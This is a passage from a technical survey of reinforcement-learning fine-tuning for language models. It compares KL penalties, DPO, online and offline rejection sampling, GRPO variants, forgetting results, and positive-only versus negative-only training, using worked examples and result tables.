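With the named penalty, the resulting policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{A(o)/\beta}$, which leaves low-advantage answers with much less probability than GRPO's penalty does. For example, when $\beta=0.04$, the probability of an answer with an advantage of −1, relative to one with an advantage of 0, falls from its reference value by a factor of 26 under GRPO's penalty and would fall by a factor of $e^{25}$, about 70 billion, under the named penalty.

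Even so, the KL penalty barely limits the final success rate. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer ends with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, or 0.998 for $\beta=0.04$, provided the reference model gives it a nonzero probability. Part of the reason is that dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it, and the standard deviation shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

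### Corrections to the KL term

Vojnovic and Yun suggested multiplying the KL estimate by the importance ratio $\rho$. The ratio equals 1 at the first update after sampling, so the estimate's value does not change, but the ratio's derivative adds the missing term, and the coefficient becomes $\beta\rho\log x$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same cancellation.

DeepSeek made this correction itself in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The paper explains that the original estimate gives unbounded weights to tokens whose probability has fallen far below its value under the reference model, and that the resulting noise builds up and destabilizes training. It also reports that different domains need penalties of different strength, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

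Kezhao Liu, Renbiao Liu and colleagues point out in an online note that the loss $\tfrac12(\log x)^2$ also produces the coefficient $\beta\log x$ when the answers come from the current model. This alternative needs no importance ratio at the first update.

All these corrections treat each token separately and ignore its effect on later contexts. PPO's penalty, which is part of the reward, also accounts for that effect.

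Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared this PPO-style penalty with GRPO's original one, using the same REINFORCE baseline for both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Both penalties gave stable training, and the PPO-style penalty scored higher. With $\beta=0.05$, the average relative improvements were:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
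|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Two other combinations did worse. Using $-\log x$ as a loss made several runs unstable, which is consistent with the term adding only noise. Putting GRPO's estimate into the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ tested.

The results favour the correct gradient, but they do not show that the direction of the penalty caused the difference. The same $\beta$ can impose very different restrictions under the two penalties, as the two-token example shows. Shah and colleagues also found that a smaller $\beta$ gave better scores with both penalties. GRPO's penalty may therefore have scored lower partly because it was stronger.

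### DPO and pairs of answers

For one special case, DPO fits the same analysis. Sample two answers from the current model, train only if exactly one is correct, and suppose that the model still equals the reference model. Original DPO then gives the coefficients $\pm\beta/2$. Such a pair occurs with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the expected update is

$$2p(1-p)\cdot\frac{\beta}{2}\,(s_+-s_-)=\beta\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

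A method can compare pairs of responses and still optimize an objective based on $p$. For example, GRPO with groups of two compares pairs and maximizes $p$ throughout training.

Once the model has moved away from the reference model, an answer's correctness no longer determines its weight in DPO, even on average over groups with the same success rate. This is because of the sigmoid in DPO's coefficient, $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-h)$, where $h$ depends on how far training has shifted the probabilities of both answers in the pair. The same correct answer can get a coefficient of 0.012 when paired with one wrong answer and 0.088 when paired with another.

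An objective that adds up separate scores for single answers cannot reproduce this, because its derivative with respect to one answer's log-probability does not depend on the other answer's log-probability. In DPO, that derivative changes with the other answer's log-probability at a rate of $\beta^2\sigma(h)\sigma(-h)$, which is never zero.

DPO still has a well-defined objective, but it is defined over pairs of answers and depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities. If training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, $h$ rises by $2\beta$ and the objective improves, even though both answers have become less likely. If the lost probability goes to other wrong answers, the success rate falls while the objective improves.

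## Experiments that change where the training answers come from

Two methods with the same gradient coefficient can produce different models if their training answers come from different sources. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A and B are correct and C is wrong. The coefficient is always 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer has its own logit, and the calculation removes sampling noise by following the average update, in very small steps.

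Offline rejection sampling draws answers from the frozen starting model and discards every C. Six in seven of the remaining answers are A, so the model ends up answering A with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7. After SFT on demonstrations that all contain B, the model answers only B.

Online and offline rejection sampling start with the same update. The average push on a correct answer's logit is $\pi(o)(1-p)$, which is 0.18 for A and 0.03 for B, so A gains on B. The offline data still contain one B for every six As, so later updates bring the ratio back to 6 to 1. With online sampling, the next batch reflects A's larger lead, which then grows further. When the success rate reaches 99%, A is 33 times as likely as B, and in the limit only A remains.

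The table gives the probabilities at a success rate of 99%, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{start}})$ at that success rate and in the limit. The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms.

| Training | A | B | C | KL at 99% | KL in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline rejection sampling | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Online rejection sampling | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
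| SFT on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 2.30 |

A model that always answers correctly is at least $\log(1/0.7)=0.36$ from the start. One that always answers A is at $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$, and one that always answers B is at $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$. An online run that has almost eliminated C is therefore between 0.36 and 0.51. SFT ends far from the start here only because the demonstrations contain B, and it would end at 0.51 if they were demonstrations of A.

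All three models earn nearly the full reward on this prompt. Any harm from the longer journey would have to appear elsewhere, such as on tasks the model could do before training.

### Offline and online rejection sampling in *DeepSeekMath*

*DeepSeekMath* compared the two kinds of rejection sampling in 2024. It further trained an SFT model with 1.3 billion parameters in four ways: offline rejection sampling, online rejection sampling, GRPO with one score per answer, and GRPO with a score for every reasoning step. It tested the resulting models on two mathematics benchmarks.

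Early in training, the two versions of rejection sampling scored about the same, but later the online version scored clearly higher. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the current model and the frozen one write similar answers at first and less similar ones as training goes on. In the three-answer example, too, the first update is identical and the later ones differ.

GRPO scored higher than online rejection sampling, and scoring every step worked better than giving each answer one score. *DeepSeekMath* attributes GRPO's better result to its varying coefficients. But GRPO also used scores from a reward model, while rejection sampling used the correctness rule, so the comparison changes two components. Only the two rejection-sampling runs isolate the effect of the data source. The paper plots all four results as curves and gives no table of final scores, so the size of the gaps is hard to judge.

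Another experiment sampled $K$ answers to each problem from a 7B model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised Maj@$K$, the accuracy of a majority vote among the $K$ answers, but not Pass@$K$, the share of problems for which at least one of the $K$ answers is correct. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training made the model produce correct answers more often on problems it could already solve, but did not improve its fundamental abilities.

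One measure can improve while the other barely changes. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote among 64 samples will usually pick the wrong answer, but at least one sample is almost certain to be right, so pass@64 is already close to 100%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the vote will usually be correct, while pass@64 will barely move.

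*DeepSeekMath* suggests that its data source may explain why pass@$K$ stayed flat. All the prompts came from the instruction-tuning data, and the model sampled its answers with an ordinary method that favours likely tokens. The paper proposes trying unfamiliar prompts and search-based sampling, so it does not treat the flat pass@$K$ as a property of GRPO's coefficient.

### Crossing the data source with negative coefficients

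The GRPO comparison does not show whether fresh answers or penalties for wrong ones matter more. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied both factors in preference training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) later tested combinations of the same two factors to study forgetting.

| Answers | Negative coefficients | Tajwar and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues |
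|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | SFT on preferred answers | SFT |
| Fixed | Yes | DPO | SimPO |
| Current model | No | SFT on the best samples | REINFORCE with rewards 1 and 0 |
| Current model | Yes | PPO, online DPO | GRPO |

Tajwar and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they controlled which answers earned the highest reward. In one pair, a language model learned from preferences about answer length. One task rewarded the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and the other rewarded answers of average length, which it wrote very often.

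To vary how current the data were, the researchers sampled between 64 and 256 answers at a time and trained on them in batches of 64. With 256 answers, the model takes four steps before it samples again, so the later steps use answers from a slightly older version of the model. When the reward favoured short answers, PPO runs that sampled more often reached short answers sooner. When it favoured answers of average length, the sampling frequency made little difference. Frequent sampling helped most in a third task, where the target was again short answers but most answers in the preference data had been truncated and no longer resembled the model's own.

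The effect of negative coefficients followed a similar pattern. With fixed pairs, DPO clearly beat SFT on the preferred answers when the target was short, but the two performed about the same when the target was of average length. DPO also gained more reward than SFT on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, two data sets of preferences over ordinary assistant answers. Online DPO, which takes its pairs from fresh samples, did best on both short-answer tasks.

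The algebra of baselines explains part of this. A negative coefficient may leave the objective unchanged on fresh samples, but it changes the objective on fixed answers. SFT on preferred answers only trains the model to imitate them, so if none is very short, the model isn't trained to write very short ones. Lowering the probability of the longer answer in each pair can lead the model to write answers shorter than any in its data.

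Going beyond the data is also risky, because the probability that training takes from some answers can move to any others. Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers during DPO. With a 1.4B model on AlpacaFarm, both fell, so the probability went to answers outside the pairs. With a 7B model on UltraFeedback, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They suspect that the larger model and the more distinct pairs caused the different result, since UltraFeedback often pairs a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. The two runs differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot confirm either cause.

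Their theory describes on-policy training and negative coefficients as two ways of being "mode-seeking", which means moving probability quickly onto a few good answers. Suppose the model gives three answers the probabilities 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, and the target is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, as SFT does, pushes the first two logits up by 0.25 and 0.40, so the larger push goes to the second answer, which is further below its target. Reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, as on-policy training with a KL penalty does, pushes them up by 0.41 and 0.17, so the larger push goes to the first answer, which is already more likely than the second.

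Both directions have the same optimum in this example, so the bias is temporary. In the three-answer example, A's lead becomes permanent because online rejection sampling has no KL penalty and no target for B.

### Forgetting after training on a new task

A model trained on a new task can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. The SFT demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

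A method can avoid forgetting by learning little. To rule this out, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their performance on old tasks, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial part, with the steepest loss in mathematics.

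The experiments covered all four combinations of data source and coefficient sign on the chemistry questions. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, which is online rejection sampling, behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. On-policy training therefore resisted forgetting without negative coefficients, and negative coefficients did not prevent forgetting in a model trained on fixed answers.

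The SimPO run is the least controlled comparison in the design. SimPO is a preference method without a reference model. In the form used here, it gives the correct answer the coefficient $\sigma(1-\Delta)$ and the wrong answer $-\sigma(1-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the correct answer's lead in log-probability. The coefficient's magnitude falls from 0.73 at $\Delta=0$ to 0.018 at $\Delta=5$, so SimPO differs from SFT in more than the presence of a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues chose it because simply raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones was unstable. The wrong answers also came from an external model, so the squeezing effect may have been severe.

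The grid also covers only one task and one 3B model. Another model wrote all the fixed answers, so the results do not show whether the harm comes from using another model's answers or from fixing the answers in advance.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even label counts as correct for an image of an even digit, so the task has many perfect solutions, like the prompt with answers A and B. The old task was to recognize items of clothing.

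They trained this network in hundreds of ways and compared forgetting with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{start}}\|\pi_\theta)$, measured on the new task. SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit with this KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL in the opposite direction and 34% for the total change in the weights. For the language models, the fit with KL explained 71%.

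A correlation alone would not establish the cause, so they also changed the training data directly. They calculated which label distribution, among all those with perfect accuracy, was closest to the starting network's, and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. Because SFT's coefficient is 1 in all these runs, they are good evidence that the distribution of the training answers matters. However, they ran the test with the calculated distribution only on the digit network.

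The ideal distribution is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. In the three-answer example, this gives the two correct answers probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7. Offline rejection sampling trains the model toward this same distribution.

### Whether on-policy training finds the closest solution

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and argue for a principle they call "RL's Razor", that policy gradients converge to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. Their proof treats training as repeated rounds, each of which removes the wrong answers from the current model's distribution and then fits the model to what remains. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, the one that remains has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$, where old is the current model's distribution.

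The theorem assumes that the model fits the remaining distribution exactly in every round, or with errors whose sum over all rounds is finite. In the three-answer example, an exact fit is the same as offline rejection sampling trained to convergence. It gives probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7 after the first round, and later rounds change nothing.

Ordinary policy-gradient training takes one or a few steps before sampling again. In the example, small steps move the model past the closest solution towards A alone, because the average update raises A's logit six times as much as B's. Removing C and rescaling would raise both by the same amount. An update that raised both equally would preserve the 6 to 1 ratio and end at the closest solution.

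The theorem therefore does not cover the training most experiments use. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks generally lack the geometry the proof requires. The example supports the weaker claim that on-policy training stays fairly close to the start because it can only reinforce answers the model already samples. On-policy training ends at 0.51 nats, while the minimum is 0.36 and SFT on B ends at 2.30.

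The ranking is the same in the KL direction that predicted forgetting. At a success rate of 99%, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{start}}\|\pi_\theta)$ is 0.78 for offline rejection sampling, 0.86 for the online version and 3.19 for SFT on B. If distance from the starting policy determines how much a model forgets, offline rejection sampling should forget least.

### When the model's own answers cause forgetting

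Experiments on language models contradict that prediction. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) included offline rejection sampling under the name Self-SFT. In this method, the starting model generates five answers to each prompt, and SFT trains it on the correct ones. Ordinary SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Self-SFT, ordinary SFT and GRPO all ran for two epochs (passes through the data).

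The target tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. The measure of forgetting was the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also estimated $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{start}}\|\pi_\theta)$. Each cell gives the drop in percentage points, followed by the KL divergence:

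| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9; 52.4 | 26.2; 61.1 | 1.6; 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6; 39.3 | 28.9; 48.4 | 0.3; 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3; 796.7 | 24.2; 1254.7 | −0.6; 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0; 25.0 | 6.2; 47.8 | 0.6; 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0; 3.0 | 11.9; 9.2 | 0.5; 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5; 896.1 | 29.5; 846.6 | 0.9; 34.9 |

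Self-SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO in most rows, and in three of the six it caused more than SFT on another model's answers. Severe forgetting can therefore occur even when a model trains on its own answers.

The KL column partly supports the theory of Shenfeld and colleagues. Self-SFT moved much further from the starting model than GRPO did, so its forgetting is consistent with their theory. But the results contradict the assumption that training on the starting model's correct answers keeps a real model close to the start.

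KL also doesn't reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT forgets more. The one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six rows. The relationship between KL and forgetting varies by task too. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on the knowledge task, but under one point at a KL of 34.9 on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across all their runs. Pooling tasks with such different scales probably lowers that figure.

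The GRPO loss in this table included a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$, which may partly explain GRPO's small divergences. Removing the penalty left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty is not the main reason for GRPO's low forgetting.

### Why the example and the experiment disagree

In the three-answer calculation, offline rejection sampling has unlimited samples. With only five samples from the starting model, B fails to appear 59% of the time, and in most of those cases a perfect fit to the accepted answers leaves the model producing only A. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so five samples miss almost every correct answer the model could have written.

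Where the training answers come from can greatly affect the divergence. A 200-token answer whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 under the starting model has a total log-probability of −60. A model that memorizes five such answers and produces each one a fifth of the time has moved $60-\log 5\approx58$ nats from the start, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{start}})$. If the starting model's success rate is 0.7, a model that learned its full distribution of correct answers would have moved only 0.36 nats.

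Online training also uses a few samples at a time, but it generates new ones for each batch. If one batch happens to reinforce a particular wording, the next will rarely contain that wording, so the accidental effect has little chance to accumulate. Training on a fixed data set repeats the effect in every epoch.

Two passes through the data are probably too few for full memorization, so the calculation only gives an extreme case. Another result from Chen and colleagues also suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation. They recorded the answers from a GRPO run and trained a model on them with SFT. Although these answers were fixed too, the model learned almost as much as under GRPO and forgot only slightly more.

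Self-SFT forgot less with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ than with $10^{-4}$, but it did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten epochs. Lowering the learning rate of offline rejection sampling therefore did not reproduce GRPO's trade-off between target accuracy and forgetting.

In a variant called Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of every epoch and trains on the correct ones, each still with a coefficient of 1. Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Its recent samples worked better than the frozen ones in Self-SFT, and this comparison is the closest language-model counterpart to the three-answer example.

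Iterative-SFT generates new answers in each epoch and also uses a newer model to generate them. Drawing new answers from the frozen model in every epoch would separate the effects of these two changes. If the trained model then forgot little, Self-SFT's forgetting would probably come from repeating a small data set. If it forgot as much as under Self-SFT, the age of the model that generates the answers would matter more.

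Sampling once per epoch takes less compute than sampling at every step, and the samples were recent enough for these tasks. How old samples can become in large reinforcement-learning runs is a separate problem, which involves importance ratios and clipping.

### A picture with old and new modes

Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on modes, the peaks of a distribution. They represent the model's old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves on a line, and train a simulated model to cover the new task's curve. The SFT-like update uses samples from that curve, while the RL-like update uses samples from the model.

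If the simulated model has a single peak, it must leave the old curve to reach the new one. The SFT-like update then forgets slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.70 for the RL-like update. If the model has a second peak, the RL-like update forgets less. It loses almost none of the overlap because it shifts the second peak and leaves the first in place, while the SFT-like update loses 0.12.

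A language model's output distribution surely has more than one peak, so the second simulation is the better analogy. But the RL-like update's advantage depends on how far the second peak has to move. When Chen and colleagues increased that distance, the RL-like update began to cause forgetting too. On-policy training therefore offers less protection against forgetting on tasks that are far from anything the model can already do.

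### Selective updates as a rival explanation

The same paper tested whether the coefficient could explain the low forgetting. It replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, again with rewards of 1 and 0. On the knowledge and arithmetic tasks, the 7B and 8B models still forgot nothing measurable, but in most cases they learned less than with GRPO. On arithmetic, for instance, the Llama model gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

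Low forgetting is less impressive when a model has learned little, so it is fairest to compare methods with similar gains. With REINFORCE, the Llama model gained 17.8 points on instruction following and lost 7.7 points on its other abilities. With GRPO it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4, and with SFT it gained 25.2 and lost 27.8. Changing the data source had the larger effect here, but the coefficient may also have had an effect.

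Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the coefficient more importance in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also processes images, on seven tasks in sequence. After SFT on all seven, accuracy on the science task had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%. On MMMU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%.

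Other papers disagree about what this account claims. Shenfeld and colleagues say it credits negative examples, while Chen and colleagues say it credits a form of advantage estimation. In their June 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues credit selective updates, in which reinforcement learning concentrates on prompts the model can partly solve and learns little from prompts beyond its ability. SFT trains on every demonstration, regardless of difficulty.

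This kind of selection doesn't require negative coefficients, since online rejection sampling and Self-SFT also ignore a prompt when every sampled answer is wrong. Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so avoiding prompts that are too hard may help, but it cannot be enough to prevent forgetting.

GRPO's filter was also looser in these runs than the explanation suggests. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but half have the right format, four get a reward of 0.1 and four get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been correct. A prompt beyond the model's ability drops out only when its answers all have the right format or all lack it.

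SFT also used a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning ($10^{-5}$ versus $10^{-6}$). Since a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting under Self-SFT, some of the gap that Lai and colleagues report may come from the learning rate rather than the method.

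## Experiments that change the gradient coefficient

When every method trains on answers from the current model, the methods differ mainly in the coefficient. With a correctness reward, coefficients of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones give the same expected update as 0 and −1, or 0.5 and −0.5, because the difference between the two coefficients is the same.

These choices do differ in gradient noise. The table lists the mean square of the coefficient, a rough measure of this noise. When the coefficient is a 0-or-1 reward minus a baseline $b$, its mean square is $(p-b)^2+p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a reward of 1.

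| Correct, wrong | Baseline $b$ | Mean square at $p=0.1$ | at 0.5 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (correct answers only) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, −1 (wrong answers only) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $1-p$, $-p$ | $p$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Several of the experiments use rewards of +1 and −1, which are twice the values in the second row. Training only on correct answers should therefore suit a model that is usually wrong, and training only on wrong answers should suit one that is usually right.

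### Rejection sampling, REINFORCE and GRPO on the same samples

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the main methods on problems from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the weaker LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards of +1 and −1. In each round, the model generated four answers to each of 1,024 prompts and was trained on them in mini-batches of 512. The scores below are accuracies averaged over 16 answers per problem on the benchmarks Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

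| Method | Qwen 7B | LLaMA 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| Rejection sampling (RAFT) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ is rejection sampling with importance ratios and clipping. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the prompts whose four answers are all correct or all wrong.

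Plain rejection sampling trails GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen, but negative coefficients aren't the only difference between the two methods. GRPO also has importance ratios and clipping. Adding both to rejection sampling shrinks the gap to 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA. Adding the ratios without clipping made rejection sampling worse.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed around round 100 and ended slightly behind. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.90 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and zero for a model that always picks the same token. For both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. A model with low entropy writes similar answers, so it finds few new solutions to learn from. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper clipping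 limit for LLaMA, entropy held steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training.

### What the GRPO ablation isolates

REINFORCE has negative coefficients but scored below RAFT++ on both models. To find out what GRPO adds to REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues changed one part at a time on LLaMA and compared rewards during training. The table gives the coefficients for groups of four answers.

| Variant of REINFORCE | One correct: correct, wrong | All wrong | All correct | Training reward |
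|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +1, −1 | −1 | +1 | reference |
| Subtract the group average | +1.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | no improvement |
| Drop all-correct groups | +1, −1 | −1 | 0 | little change |
| Drop all-wrong groups | +1, −1 | 0 | +1 | large improvement |
| Drop both | +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | slightly better still |
| Drop both, divide by the standard deviation | +1.15, −1.15 | 0 | 0 | little further gain |

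They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring prompts with no correct answer, and that normalizing the rewards contributes little.

Noise can explain why dropping these prompts helps. On average, penalizing wrong answers makes correct ones more likely, even when a group contains no correct answer. With the all-wrong groups included, each prompt's expected update is $2\nabla_\theta p$. Without them it is

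$$\big(2-(1-p)^3\big)\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

because a correct answer always keeps its coefficient, while a wrong one loses it when the other three are wrong too. At $p=0.1$ the weight falls from 2 to 1.27, so the filter discards useful signal. But 66% of groups at that success rate are all wrong, and each of them pushes down four particular answers without indicating a better one. A model like LLaMA, which started at 13% on the test benchmarks, probably produced many such groups.

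However, the second row of the table doesn't fit the conclusion. Subtracting the group average also gives every all-wrong group a coefficient of zero, yet it did not raise the reward, and it increased the KL divergence from the starting model. If subtracting the average doesn't help and dividing by the standard deviation hardly matters, GRPO should not have beaten REINFORCE by 4.2 points on LLaMA.

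The two steps may interact, or results may vary more between single runs than the curves show. The experiment is good evidence that all-wrong groups harm REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, but weaker evidence that GRPO works because it drops them.

### Training on only the correct or only the wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues split the same ±1 reward in two, training one model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. They trained on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight answers per prompt, and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 256 answers per problem. Each cell gives Pass@1, then Pass@256.

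| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2; 96.9 | 6.1; 46.7 | 41.0; 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6; 96.3 | 8.5; 43.3 | 62.0; 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3; 95.5 | 10.3; 50.0 | 61.7; 97.5 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1; 91.2 | 11.6; 43.3 | 62.6; 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7; 96.9 | 10.0; 53.3 | 60.9; 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6; 96.7 | 10.6; 56.7 | 62.0; 97.5 |

A model trained without any correct answers came within a point of GRPO's Pass@1 on all three benchmarks. A model trained on correct answers did about as well at Pass@1 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. On MATH, its Pass@4 was 81.6, below the untrained model's 83.7.

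Negative-only training raised Pass@1 and seems to have preserved Pass@256 rather than improved it. At 256 attempts, it tied with the starting model on MATH and AMC23 and led by two problems out of 30 on AIME. Zhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that it improves on the starting model at every number of attempts.

The difference was larger on Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Training on correct answers alone did not improve the model and clearly lowered Pass@$k$ on MATH and AMC23. Training on wrong answers alone brought its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, close to GRPO's 93.9 and to the 94.5 the model reaches with thinking switched on.

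Weighted-REINFORCE gives correct answers a coefficient of +0.1 and wrong answers −1. The gap is 1.1 on every prompt, so the objective is still the success rate, and the coefficients equal 1.1 times those of ordinary REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.91. At a success rate of 0.76, with the gap scaled to 1, the mean square of these coefficients is 0.20, compared with 0.24 when training on wrong answers only and 0.76 when training on correct answers only, which makes the last option the noisiest of the three.

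### Why negative-only training keeps answers diverse

Zhu and colleagues explain the result through the gradient on the logits. A negative update raises the logits of the alternatives to the sampled token in proportion to their probabilities, while a positive update lowers them all, including those of tokens that would have led to another correct solution. Negative updates also barely change the probabilities of near-certain tokens, so the model keeps ordinary grammar that appears in wrong answers. The updates stop when the model no longer makes mistakes on a prompt.

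An entropy bonus, by contrast, keeps a model's outputs varied by changing the logits according to the tokens' probabilities. For tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it pushes the logits by −0.23, +0.09 and +0.14, so the least likely token gets the largest boost, whether or not that token makes sense.

Proportional redistribution cannot be the whole explanation, because the average update is the same whether training uses only correct answers or only wrong ones. In the earlier three-answer prompt, the correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and the wrong answer C has 0.3. Training on correct answers changes the logits of A, B and C by (0.4, −0.1, −0.3) when it samples A and by (−0.6, 0.9, −0.3) when it samples B. Training on wrong answers changes them by (0.6, 0.1, −0.7) when it samples C. Weighted by sampling probability, both average to (0.18, 0.03, −0.21), so A's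 logit rises relative to B's at the same rate.

Positive-only and negative-only training differ in noise, particularly for B, the rare correct answer. The push on B's logit has a variance of 0.086 under positive-only training and 0.002 under negative-only training. A group of eight samples contains no B 43% of the time, and positive-only training then lowers B's logit if any A appears. Negative-only training never lowers B's logit, because B is never wrong.

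The third part of Zhu and colleagues' explanation, that negative updates stop, also holds. Suppose C has disappeared and A and B are equally likely. Negative-only training makes no more updates. Positive-only training continues, and 73% of groups of eight contain more of one answer than the other. Each such group shifts the distribution towards the answer that happened to appear more often, and the next group is sampled from that shifted distribution. Diversity can therefore still fall even though every sampled answer is already correct.

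Unlike this calculation, real training also makes several updates on each batch, clips them and divides by the length of the answer. These steps may contribute to the measured difference in entropy.

### When one half of the signal is not enough

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models and found that performance declined when negative-only training ran for hundreds of steps. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the positive-only and negative-only training from three starting points and compared each with DAPO, which trains on both kinds of sample.

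On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only correct or only wrong answers raised the reward, but less than DAPO did. Training on only wrong answers matched DAPO at Pass@32 but did not exceed it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, got worse with either method. Qwen3-8B-Base began guessing answers without reasoning when trained on only correct answers. When it was trained on only wrong answers, its reward fluctuated and its output eventually became garbled.

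One would expect the garbled text if penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens and nothing moves it toward good ones. Even a small positive coefficient moves probability toward good tokens, which fits Zhu and colleagues' observation that Weighted-REINFORCE did not decline over long runs.

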